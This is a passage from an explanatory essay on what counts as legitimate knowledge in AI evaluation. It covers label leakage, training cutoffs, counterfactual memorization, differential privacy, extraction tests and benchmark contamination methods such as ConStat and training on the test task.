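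Some hospital prediction models use information that becomes available only after the prediction date. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) examines models that predict what will happen to patients during a hospital stay from the diagnostic codes for that same stay. Staff finalize those codes only after discharge. One code records brain death, which makes it easy to "predict" that a patient will die in hospital. While a doctor is treating the patient, that code does not exist yet, so the doctor cannot rely on the model's score.

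For the same reason, recall need not be a fault. If someone published a photograph of the roof before t, a surveyor could look it up, and a model that has memorized it is just as useful.

But the argument establishes only usefulness. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that models may have access to human forecasts of the events in the test. Users of the prediction site Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model could copy the market's probability without breaking any date rule. Its forecast might be good, but it would not be evidence that the model forecasts as well as people do.

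### Answers without a date

Nobody could know the result of an election or the price of a share before a certain moment. There is no such moment for a theorem, which was true before anyone proved it, or for the name of a bird in a photograph, which any birdwatcher could have given on the day the photograph was taken.

A tester in 2026 gives a model a competition problem from 2010. If t is the day of the test, K includes the published solution, so reciting it is legitimate. The copies of test problems that Schaeffer and colleagues planted in their experiments would also count as fair knowledge. If t is the day before the problem appeared, K excludes the solution along with sixteen years of unrelated text, and hardly any current model meets that restriction.

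A defender can instead use the date when someone first published the answer. This works for new theorems, because a model whose training ended earlier cannot be reciting the published proof. It doesn't work for the bird, because its species may have had a name for two centuries and the test is meant to check whether the model knows that name. The worry is that the model saw this particular photograph with its label, and the age of the name doesn't show whether it did.

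### Dates that cannot be trusted

The evidence often lacks a clear date, even when the target has one. Rosset and colleagues had this problem at IBM when they used companies' websites to predict which companies would buy IBM products. They had only the current version of each site, and some sites mentioned IBM's Websphere because the company had already bought it. A model trained on those sites would have learned to predict the purchase from the word.

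Search engines have the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize. The ranking of results can also leak later information, even if every page is old. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the period before December 2018 prominently showed pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues can only hypothesize that later interest pushed those pages up, but whatever the cause, a model asked whether the virus came from a laboratory would have received a hint.

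Correcting data after the prediction date can cause leakage. The energy company Enron substantially revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A model that forecasts from the 2000 accounts in such a database uses information that no investor had in 2000.

The cautious response is to exclude anything without a reliable date. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* does this unless the researcher states an assumption about when the information was available. Such a rule can leave very little evidence. Lu and Setiawan found a trustworthy publication date for only 40% of 5,565 pieces of evidence in a fact-checking benchmark. When they kept only evidence they could date no later than the claim, 54% of the claims in one test set had none left.

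Training cutoffs are uncertain too. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for the meeting. They caution that this may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as a firm limit. Ludwig and colleagues trust the release date only for models with published weights, because developers can alter a closed model without announcing it.

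### Questions that give away their answers

Even if every document is correctly dated and the model has read nothing written after t, the choice of question can still reveal later information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 who wants questions with known answers can include this one only because the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work this out without having read that she died.

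If S is the fact that the tester chose this question, the relevant uncertainty is H(Y|X,K,S). For the question about the Queen, this is zero even if H(Y|X,K) is large and K contains nothing from after 2021.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to events that happened early. One set of test questions, all resolved by January 2024, included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have been final by then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set were about events that had resolved early. In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a model with information about when they had resolved.

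Questions written from news reports leak their answers in a different way, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One set of such questions asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right, although its creators had added altered versions with the opposite answer.

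A defender of the date rule can fairly reply that the rule already forbids this, because the tester's choice of questions is itself later information. Testers must therefore date their questions as well as their documents. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. That removes the question about the Queen but not the one about Detroit. The safest method is to write the questions before the events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years.

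### Permission

Checking the date also doesn't establish whether a developer was entitled to use the information. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had put the drafts of his unpublished work on related problems into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He asked the company whether the model behind its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had trained on them, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that he got no answer. OpenAI says that it did not access his data to get the result and that the data are unlikely to have helped, but The Insider's *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»* reports that the company cannot rule out that a de-identified form of the data improved its models.

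If the drafts did reach the training data, the date rule would allow their use, because Buckmaster wrote them before the proof existed. Kaufman and colleagues' original definition is stricter, because it depends on what the client can observe, and the drafts were not open to other mathematicians. Permission to train on the drafts is a separate matter and may depend on an account setting. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that OpenAI trains on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on content from business accounts by default.

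Unpublished text can enter a model's training data, which weakens the case for testing on confidential documents. Ludwig and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that researchers may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them through its chat and programming interfaces.

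## The view that a model may use what it could have known without seeing the item

The counterfactual view counts a model's answer about an item as legitimate if a similar model, trained without that item, would also have found it. K then contains whatever a model could learn from the rest of the training data. For example, a birdwatcher who names the species in a new photograph has usually seen many other birds of that kind, and this is acceptable. The answer would be worth much less if the birdwatcher had already seen the same photograph in a book with the name printed underneath.

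The rule does not depend on dates, so it applies to questions about birds and theorems as well as elections and share prices. In the roof example, the model may use the town's roofing customs, but it gets no credit for black dots that only a photograph of the building could have shown.

### Training with and without the item

The most direct way to apply the rule is to train both kinds of model and compare them. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training text x as

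mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

The score is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. If models trained on a news report predict 70% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45%, the report's counterfactual memorization is 0.25. On the counterfactual view, a model deserves credit for the 45% that models can predict without training on the report.

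Comparing one model trained on a text with one trained without it would not be enough, because random choices in training affect a model far more than a single text does. Zhang and colleagues took about 2 million documents from each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 small models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the same 400 models gave a value for every document in the collection.

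Odd material, such as tables, text in capital letters and pages that mix languages, had the highest values. Reports of particular events came next, including one about a Texas student's suspension that scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options, nearly identical except for the company and the figures, scored only 0.04, because a model that has read a few such notices can predict most of the next one. The measure also excludes common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. A low value does not always mean that a text is easy to predict, since some texts were so garbled that even the models trained on them could not predict them.

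A training document may give the answer to a test question even if the question itself never appears in the training data. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues measure counterfactual influence, which is the same difference but scored on a second text. Training on one report about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another site's almost identical report by 12 percentage points. The gain was under 4 points for two sites' reports of the same turkey meat recall, which differed in wording and amount of detail.

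### What a smoker's record reveals

Privacy researchers had already made a similar distinction. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, imagines a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and her insurance premiums rise as a result, but they would have risen even if her record had not been in the study. Differential privacy limits only what depends on her own record, so under this definition the finding does not breach her privacy.

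Formally, a randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

For a language model, D is the training data and A(D) is the trained model. If ε is 0, a single record makes no difference. If ε is 2, adding or removing one record can make an outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

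Google DeepMind trained *VaultGemma*, a model with a billion weights, with this kind of guarantee. For any one sequence of training text, ε is at most 2, with an extra allowance of about one in nine billion. Differential privacy limits the effect of every possible text in advance, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of each text after training many models.

The guarantee is most useful for answers that are hard to guess. If a model without the item would give the right answer one time in a million, a model trained on it would do so at most about seven times in a million. The guarantee is much looser for easier answers. If the first model would be right 20% of the time, multiplying by 7.4 gives more than 100%, so only the limit on wrong answers is useful. The first model would be wrong 80% of the time, so the second must be wrong at least 80%/7.4, or about 11%, of the time, and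 could be right as much as 89% of the time. The guarantee also weakens quickly with repetition. Ten copies of the same text raise the multiplier from exp(2), or about 7.4, to exp(20), or about 485 million.

### Counting the stored bits

Both approaches depend on how the model was trained, but a tester often has only the finished model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines memorization from the finished model and the text. Its running example is a training text that asks for 2^100 and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that produces those 31 digits may have memorized them or calculated them, as a good language model should be able to do.

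Let X be the training data, Θ̂ the trained model and Θ the general process that produces such data, including the rules of language and arithmetic. The total information that the model holds about the data is

mem = H(X) − H(X|Θ̂)

This counts how many bits the model saves somebody who wants to describe the data. Unintended memorization is the part that it would still save somebody who already knew the general process:

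mem_U = H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ,Θ̂)

The rest, mem − mem_U, is generalization.

These quantities are averages over all the datasets that the process might have produced, and a tester has just one text and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with the length of the shortest description of that particular text. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but a model's predictions give an estimate, because a text to which a model assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. A second model, the reference model θ, stands in for the general process. For a text x and a trained model θ̂, unintended memorization is then

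log₂ max{p(x|θ̂), p(x|θ)} − log₂ p(x|θ)

That is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with the reference model, or zero if it saves none.

In the 2^100 example, the amount of unintended memorization depends on the reference model. Describing 31 arbitrary digits takes 31 × log₂ 10, or about 103 bits. Suppose the trained model is certain of the answer, so it needs no bits to describe it and its total memorization is 103 bits. If the reference model can do the arithmetic and gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, it needs 1 bit. The trained model's unintended memorization is then 1 bit, and the other 102 count as generalization. If the reference model cannot multiply and guesses every digit, all 103 bits count as unintended memorization, even though the trained model is the same.

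Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences to measure how much a model can store. Random data have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retains is memorization, and the experimenters know exactly how much information the data contain. As the dataset grew, the amount retained rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

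At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes. The model could store about 1 part in 1,900 of that. Seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token, which seems low for ordinary text, and a larger figure would make the fraction even smaller. The 1-in-1,900 estimate also assumes that a rate measured on models with at most 20 million weights holds for one 400 times larger, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other settings.

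A model this size therefore cannot have stored most of its training text word for word, but it could easily have stored the answers to a test. Five thousand answers of 100 bits each take up 500,000 bits, less than 0.002% of the capacity. Models also use their capacity unevenly. One that Morris and colleagues trained mostly on English could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from its first token. The texts it memorized most tended to contain rare words.

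With ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full, then began to rely more on general patterns. Once the dataset was large enough, they completed passages from their training data barely more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues, who had removed duplicates from the data, conclude that generalization explains all the remaining completions. Those completions would be legitimate under the counterfactual rule.

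### Comparing seen with unseen text

Retraining a leading model hundreds of times to check a few test questions is impractical. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how well a single model reproduces a suspect text and matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that the model cannot have seen in training. If the model reproduces both equally well, its success with the suspect text is not evidence of memorization.

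The comparison takes the form of a conformal test, which ranks the suspect text among the controls. The tester gives the model the opening of each text and scores the text by the probability that the model continues it exactly. With N controls,

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text) / (N + 1)

With 99 controls, p is 1/100, or 1%, if the suspect text beats them all, and 5/100, or 5%, if four controls equal or beat it. An unseen text of the same kind would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first only 1% of the time. p can't fall below 1%, even if the suspect text beats every control by a wide margin. A tester who will accept a false alarm only once in a thousand cases needs at least 999 controls.

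The guarantee applies to each text separately. Somebody who tests 1,000 unseen texts at the 1% level should expect about ten false alarms.

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights and public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) were false positives. This does not show which of the matching passages the model had memorized.

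Longer passages gave a clearer result. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, it succeeded with 0.74% of the seen passages and with one of the 5,000 unseen ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired titles in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. They split each book into overlapping passages, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. For the version with 70 billion weights, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

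These numbers are tiny because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A threshold of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to an average of about 29% per token, and 10⁻²¹ to about 38%. Passages above the thresholds made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, while a fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, had only one such passage. The book thresholds don't guarantee a false-alarm rate because overlapping passages are not independent draws.

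Most of this memorized text would never appear in an answer. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Within 100,000 attempts, the model could reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. To discount a correct answer, a tester therefore has to show both that the weights contain traces of the item and that those traces made the answer more likely.

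### Common phrases and guessable addresses

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a cheaper check that needs neither retraining nor unseen controls. If a text starts "The murder was committed by", a model may continue with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. Their measure counts an ending s as memorized with its opening p only if

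P(s|p) > m and P(s|p) / P(s) > n

Here P(s|p) is the probability of the ending after its own opening, and P(s) is estimated as the ending's average probability after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. The first condition picks out endings the model is reasonably likely to produce, and the second removes those it would produce after almost any opening.

With the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorized failed the second condition. The share was highest for short endings that were names, many of them names of well-known people and places. It was still around 40% in a set of 50-token endings, even though each full sequence occurred only once in the training data.

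To check the measure, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model without each of 50 sequences in turn. The prior-aware scores correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71, so they indicate fairly well which sequences rank high but cannot replace the full comparison. The 55–90% figure also depends on n, which the team set by averaging the ratio over sequences they considered easy to predict. They acknowledge that this does not control the false positive rate.

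The measure detects common phrases well but not inference. For example, the value of 2^100 is very likely after a question asking for it and almost impossible after a random opening, so the measure would count it as memorized even if the model had worked it out. Some sequences that meet both conditions may be legitimate under the counterfactual rule.

A model that completes an email address correctly can seem to be recalling it when it could have guessed it from the preceding text. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a multilingual model the text that preceded each email address in its training data. The largest version completed 1.08% of the addresses correctly. By their measure, the overlap between the preceding text and the address averaged 90% in those cases, compared with 50% in the failures. When the overlap was below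 50%, the model almost never succeeded.

Many email addresses combine a person's name with an employer's domain, so a model could often guess one it had never seen. Many of the phone numbers that the model completed correctly could be inferred in a similar way, such as from a nearby fax number that differed by a digit or two. This does not prove that the model guessed, since it may have memorized some of these addresses. But the counterfactual rule would discount an address only if the model would have failed to guess it without the training example.

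### How much to remove

The rule becomes vague when a text has near-copies. Suppose the training data contain ten near-copies of a test question. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on a random quarter of the documents, without the original, would still have a 94% chance of seeing at least one near-copy (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Models trained with and without the original would do about equally well on the question, so the measure would show hardly any memorization. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization, with a correlation of −0.39.

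This suits their purpose, which was to filter out widely repeated text and find the rare details that a model had learned from one source. They compare the distinction to the one between a person's general knowledge and memories of particular events. The same property is a serious flaw for someone running a test, because the more widely a leaked answer key spreads, the more legitimate the model's answers look.

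The obvious fix is to remove the copies along with the original, but researchers disagree about how far to go. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues find that a model can complete a text word for word even when its training data never contained that exact text. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats one of their experiments, the experimenters collect sequences that a model completes exactly from the first 25 tokens, delete every exact copy of them from the training data and train again. Liu and colleagues' model could still complete some of the deleted sequences, including a run of dates in December and a list of the first US presidents with their terms of office.

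Liu et al., Morris et al., and Tiwari et al. all take such results as a reason not to treat word-for-word completion as proof of memorization. Cooper et al. reply that Liu's and Morris's teams did not remove near-copies of the training data from the texts they treated as unseen. They argue that completing a passage is still memorization if the model has read the same passage with a different comma. Their definition treats a text as part of the training data if the data contained anything within a chosen distance of it, such as a passage that differs by a few tokens.

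Cooper and colleagues' definition is better for judging test scores, because a test question with one altered word reveals the answer as surely as an exact copy. But it doesn't explain every case, since a model can continue a run of dates by counting, whether or not it has seen a copy. It also depends on where the tester sets the limit on similarity. A paraphrase may share few words with the original and still reveal the answer, while a measure loose enough to catch every paraphrase might also exclude the general knowledge that the definition is supposed to allow. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that similarity of meaning is hard to measure without confusing memorization with generalization.

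Paraphrases probably matter more for capable models. In Zhang and colleagues' small models, shared wording could usually explain why one document strongly influenced another. They suspect that in models with a better grasp of language, a document would also strongly influence others that share only its meaning, and they suggest testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

### Facts that many sources report

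Thousands of documents report the winner of a presidential election. The model would still know the winner if any one of them were removed from its training data, so the counterfactual rule allows it to use the result. That seems right for a quiz on recent history but is clearly wrong for a test of whether the model could have forecast the election. The date rule would forbid using the result in that test.

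Differential privacy has the same limit. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of training text, so it does little to hide a fact that appears in thousands of sequences. Mary's premiums rise because of a finding that many patients' records support. Dwork wanted the definition to allow that kind of inference, whereas a tester who wants to exclude a well-known election result is trying to prevent it.

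A defender can reply by defining the item to suit each test. For an exam that may have leaked, the item is the question along with its copies, rewordings and published solutions. For an election forecast, the item is the result, and the comparison model must be trained without any document that states or implies it. For a major event, this is nearly the same as using a model trained only on earlier text. The reply works, but the tester must first decide what information would make the test unfair, and can then use the rule to measure how much that information helped.

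### Choosing the comparison model

"A similar model" is also vague. For their experiments with text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on much more data than the model under test, including all of that model's training data. The reference could therefore have memorized the item too, and anything both models memorized would count as generalization. Morris and colleagues point out that counterfactual memorization is a special case of their measure, in which the reference is another model of the same family. Using one that was not trained on the item would restore the counterfactual comparison, but would require training such a model.

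A more capable comparison model also makes more answers legitimate, because it may be able to work out answers that a smaller model could get only from the item. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the share of extractable sequences that met their stricter definition generally fell as the models grew. They take this as a sign that larger models are better at reproducing text from general patterns.

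Matched controls avoid this choice, but the tester must decide what counts as a match. If a model that had seen neither would find the controls harder to predict than the suspect text, the threshold is too low and the test raises too many false alarms. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high and the test may miss real memorization. Sometimes no good match exists. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with newer mysteries by other writers. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and reply that a memorization claim is always relative to some baseline. They ask researchers to describe their controls and qualify their claims accordingly.

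Even with a perfect comparison model, the rule concerns what a model could have done without the item. A model that could have inferred the roof pattern from local custom may have recalled a photograph instead, and its answer is allowed under the rule either way. That is reasonable if a user wants to know how the model would handle a similar building it has never seen, but it doesn't help establish whether the model inferred this particular roof's pattern.

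## The view that knowledge is part of skill and the claim being made decides

The fourth view holds that a model's knowledge is part of its skill, just as remembering the right dose of a drug is part of a pharmacist's skill. On this view, testers should discount that knowledge only if it undermines the claim that someone wants the score to support. K may therefore include everything in the weights for one claim and almost nothing for another.

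Ordinary use supports this view, since somebody who asks a model to draft a lease wants it to know the law on deposits.

An example from mathematical research also supports this view. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that the model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The model had presumably learned that theory from its training data. Its discovery was that the theory applied to this problem, which a model without that knowledge could not have seen.

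### Tests of what a model remembers

Some tests are meant to measure stored knowledge. Question-answering systems used to receive a passage containing the answer, or could search for one. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave Google's T5 language model only the question. They call this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students have to memorize the material beforehand. The question "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" does not contain the answer, so a model can succeed only by using knowledge stored in its weights.

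The team fine-tuned versions of T5 on questions and answers from three collections, without the accompanying documents. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the smallest version (220 million weights) scored 29% and the largest (11 billion) scored 50%. Additional training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest version's score to 60.5%. On WebQuestions, their best model scored 42.8%, just ahead of the best system in the comparison that could look things up. The additional training is legitimate preparation for a test of what a model knows, though it would look suspicious before a test of reading.

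The scores probably understate T5's knowledge. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that the automatic marking had rejected and found that 57 were not clearly wrong. For example, the answer key listed Karen Bradley as the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, while T5's answer was James Brokenshire, who held the post before her. The question gave no date, so either answer could be correct.

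Researchers still use closed-book tests, but can now compare the results with known training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. The models were more accurate on questions whose answers appeared in that text, and larger models answered more questions from memory. All still improved greatly when given a passage containing the answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses closed-book questions to confirm that models trained on anonymized text lack stored facts. One such model scored 3.8% on a set of factual questions, while its ordinary counterpart scored 40.3%.

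The format of the question matters as well. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's training. Once the model could produce a fact in another format, it could pick out that fact in a multiple-choice question by the expected stage in 72% of cases, but could complete a sentence with it by then in only 32%. Anyone who claims that a model "knows" something should therefore specify the question format used to test it.

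### Skill and the ability to learn

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the main argument against giving credit for knowledge. Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system better at handling new situations. He imagines a lookup table for a video game that matches the current situation to the nearest stored one and copies the action. With unlimited data, it would play very well. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

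Chollet also explains why we judge people and programs differently. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and that is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. Let L(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s, and L(s|r) the length of the shortest one that does so with r as an input. If "sol" is the shortest program that performs a task well enough, then

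P = [L(sol) − L(sol | system at the start)] / L(sol)

E = Σ [L(sol | system at step t) − L(sol | system and data at step t)] / L(sol)

G = L(sol | best training solution, system at the start) / L(sol)

P is the share of the solution that the system's prior knowledge supplies. E adds up the new, relevant information that it receives at each step of training. G is the generalization difficulty, meaning how much of the solution is still missing from the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases, even with the system's prior knowledge added. Each task then contributes

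value × skill × average of G / (P + E)

The average covers the possible courses of training, and those that don't reach the required skill count as zero.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose solution takes 1,000 bits. The first starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 400 from training, and G is 0.5, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second starts with 800 relevant bits and gets 100 from training, and G is 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11, a ninth of the first system's. Prior knowledge lowers the second system's ratio in two ways, by raising P and by limiting G, which can't exceed 1 − P. If a system's weights already contain the whole solution, G is zero and so is the ratio.

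Nobody can calculate L exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them. Chollet does not present it as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

Chollet and the defenders of knowledge can both be right because they are making different claims. A pharmacy that wants software to answer questions about doses needs evidence that the answers are correct, even if they are memorized. A laboratory that wants to know whether its system can master an unfamiliar subject needs evidence of learning, which memorized answers don't provide. Chollet accepts cases like the pharmacy's, writing that performance on a task is the right measure if and only if handling that task as specified is the end goal. Many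 buyers, however, want an assistant for work that nobody has specified yet, so both knowledge and the ability to learn matter to them.

### Scores that do not carry over

Most claims about ability cover more than the questions on the test. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) builds this into its definition of contamination, which is based on the effect on scores rather than, as is usual, on what was in the training data. Under this definition, a model is contaminated if it does better on a test, relative to other models, than its results on a comparable test would predict.

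The comparison has to allow for one test being harder than the other. ConStat therefore gives both tests to a set of reference models, finds the target model's percentile among them on the comparison test, and looks up the score at the same percentile on the original:

expected score = F⁻¹(F_ref(score on the comparison test))

inflation = actual score − expected score

Here F is the share of reference models that score no higher than a given score on the original test, and F_ref is the same share for the comparison test. In the paper's example, a model scores 72% on the original test and 60% on the comparison test. These scores differ by 12 points, but reference models that get 60% on the comparison test get only about 37% on the original, so the inflation is about 35 points. ConStat then repeats the calculation with resampled questions and reference models to check whether the inflation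 could be due to chance.

What a gap means depends on the comparison test:

| Comparison test | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New questions of the same kind | It learned these particular questions |
| Another test of the same ability | It learned the style of this test |

Dekoninck and colleagues made 61 contaminated models by fine-tuning two small models on test questions under various conditions. Their detection method, ConStat, detected 98% of them using new questions. Using reworded questions, it detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. It also estimated that the popular model Mistral 7B's score of 39% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was about 8 points too high.

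Some gaps between test scores have causes other than leakage. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 59% on GSM8K, 36 points higher than predicted from its results on MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was responsible, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts ConStat among the most practically useful methods, but notes that it needs a defensible comparison test and gives statistical rather than causal evidence. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) is more critical. It argues that nobody knows how much contamination can be detected from such performance gaps, so finding no gap doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on known contamination, and its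 estimates closely matched the true effects. But they had trained small models directly on the test, which is much more exposure than a few copies in a web crawl.

Rewording the questions is a particularly weak check. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a study of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that kept the questions' meaning made all the benchmarks significantly more resistant to contamination.

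Many people will find it odd that this definition doesn't count a model as contaminated if it memorized the answer key but would have done just as well without it. The definition may also count a model as contaminated even though its developer never trained on the test, if the developer picked it from thousands of variants for its test score. These results make sense if the claim is about how well the model will do elsewhere, but they don't help an examiner who needs to know whether the test leaked.

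### Practising for the test

Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of question without using any questions from the test. For example, they may add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or try different data mixtures and keep the one that scores best. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and say it is not malpractice.

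They measured the effect with 56 models and two tests, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

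Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared. As a check, they trained only the older models on practice material, which produced a similar advantage. That advantage also disappeared after they gave all the models the same further training.

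The newer models had mostly got better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily have more knowledge. On two other multiple-choice tests, the standard method compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and newer models did no better than older ones. When the team instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Making the reverse change on MMLU removed the newer models' advantage.

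This matters to anyone choosing between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* explains that if all models have memorized a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together and their ranking holds. Practice varies more between models. Giving models equal practice moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and moved one by 21.

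Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers responded by letting everyone do it. The team recommends giving all models the same preparation before comparing them, but this takes computing power and many practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for separate practice questions by adjusting each model with reinforcement learning at the time of the test. Afterwards, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA were much more similar. These two tests had given conflicting results for Phi-2, so part of what ConStat flags in such comparisons may be unfamiliarity with a format.

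Some developers openly prepare their models for benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. This is honest, but a score from such a model is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks its developers did not have in mind.

### Three meanings of cheating

People who call a model's success cheating may mean that somebody broke a rule, gave a false account of how the model reached the answer, or used the score as evidence for a claim it doesn't support. These accusations are often aimed at different parties.

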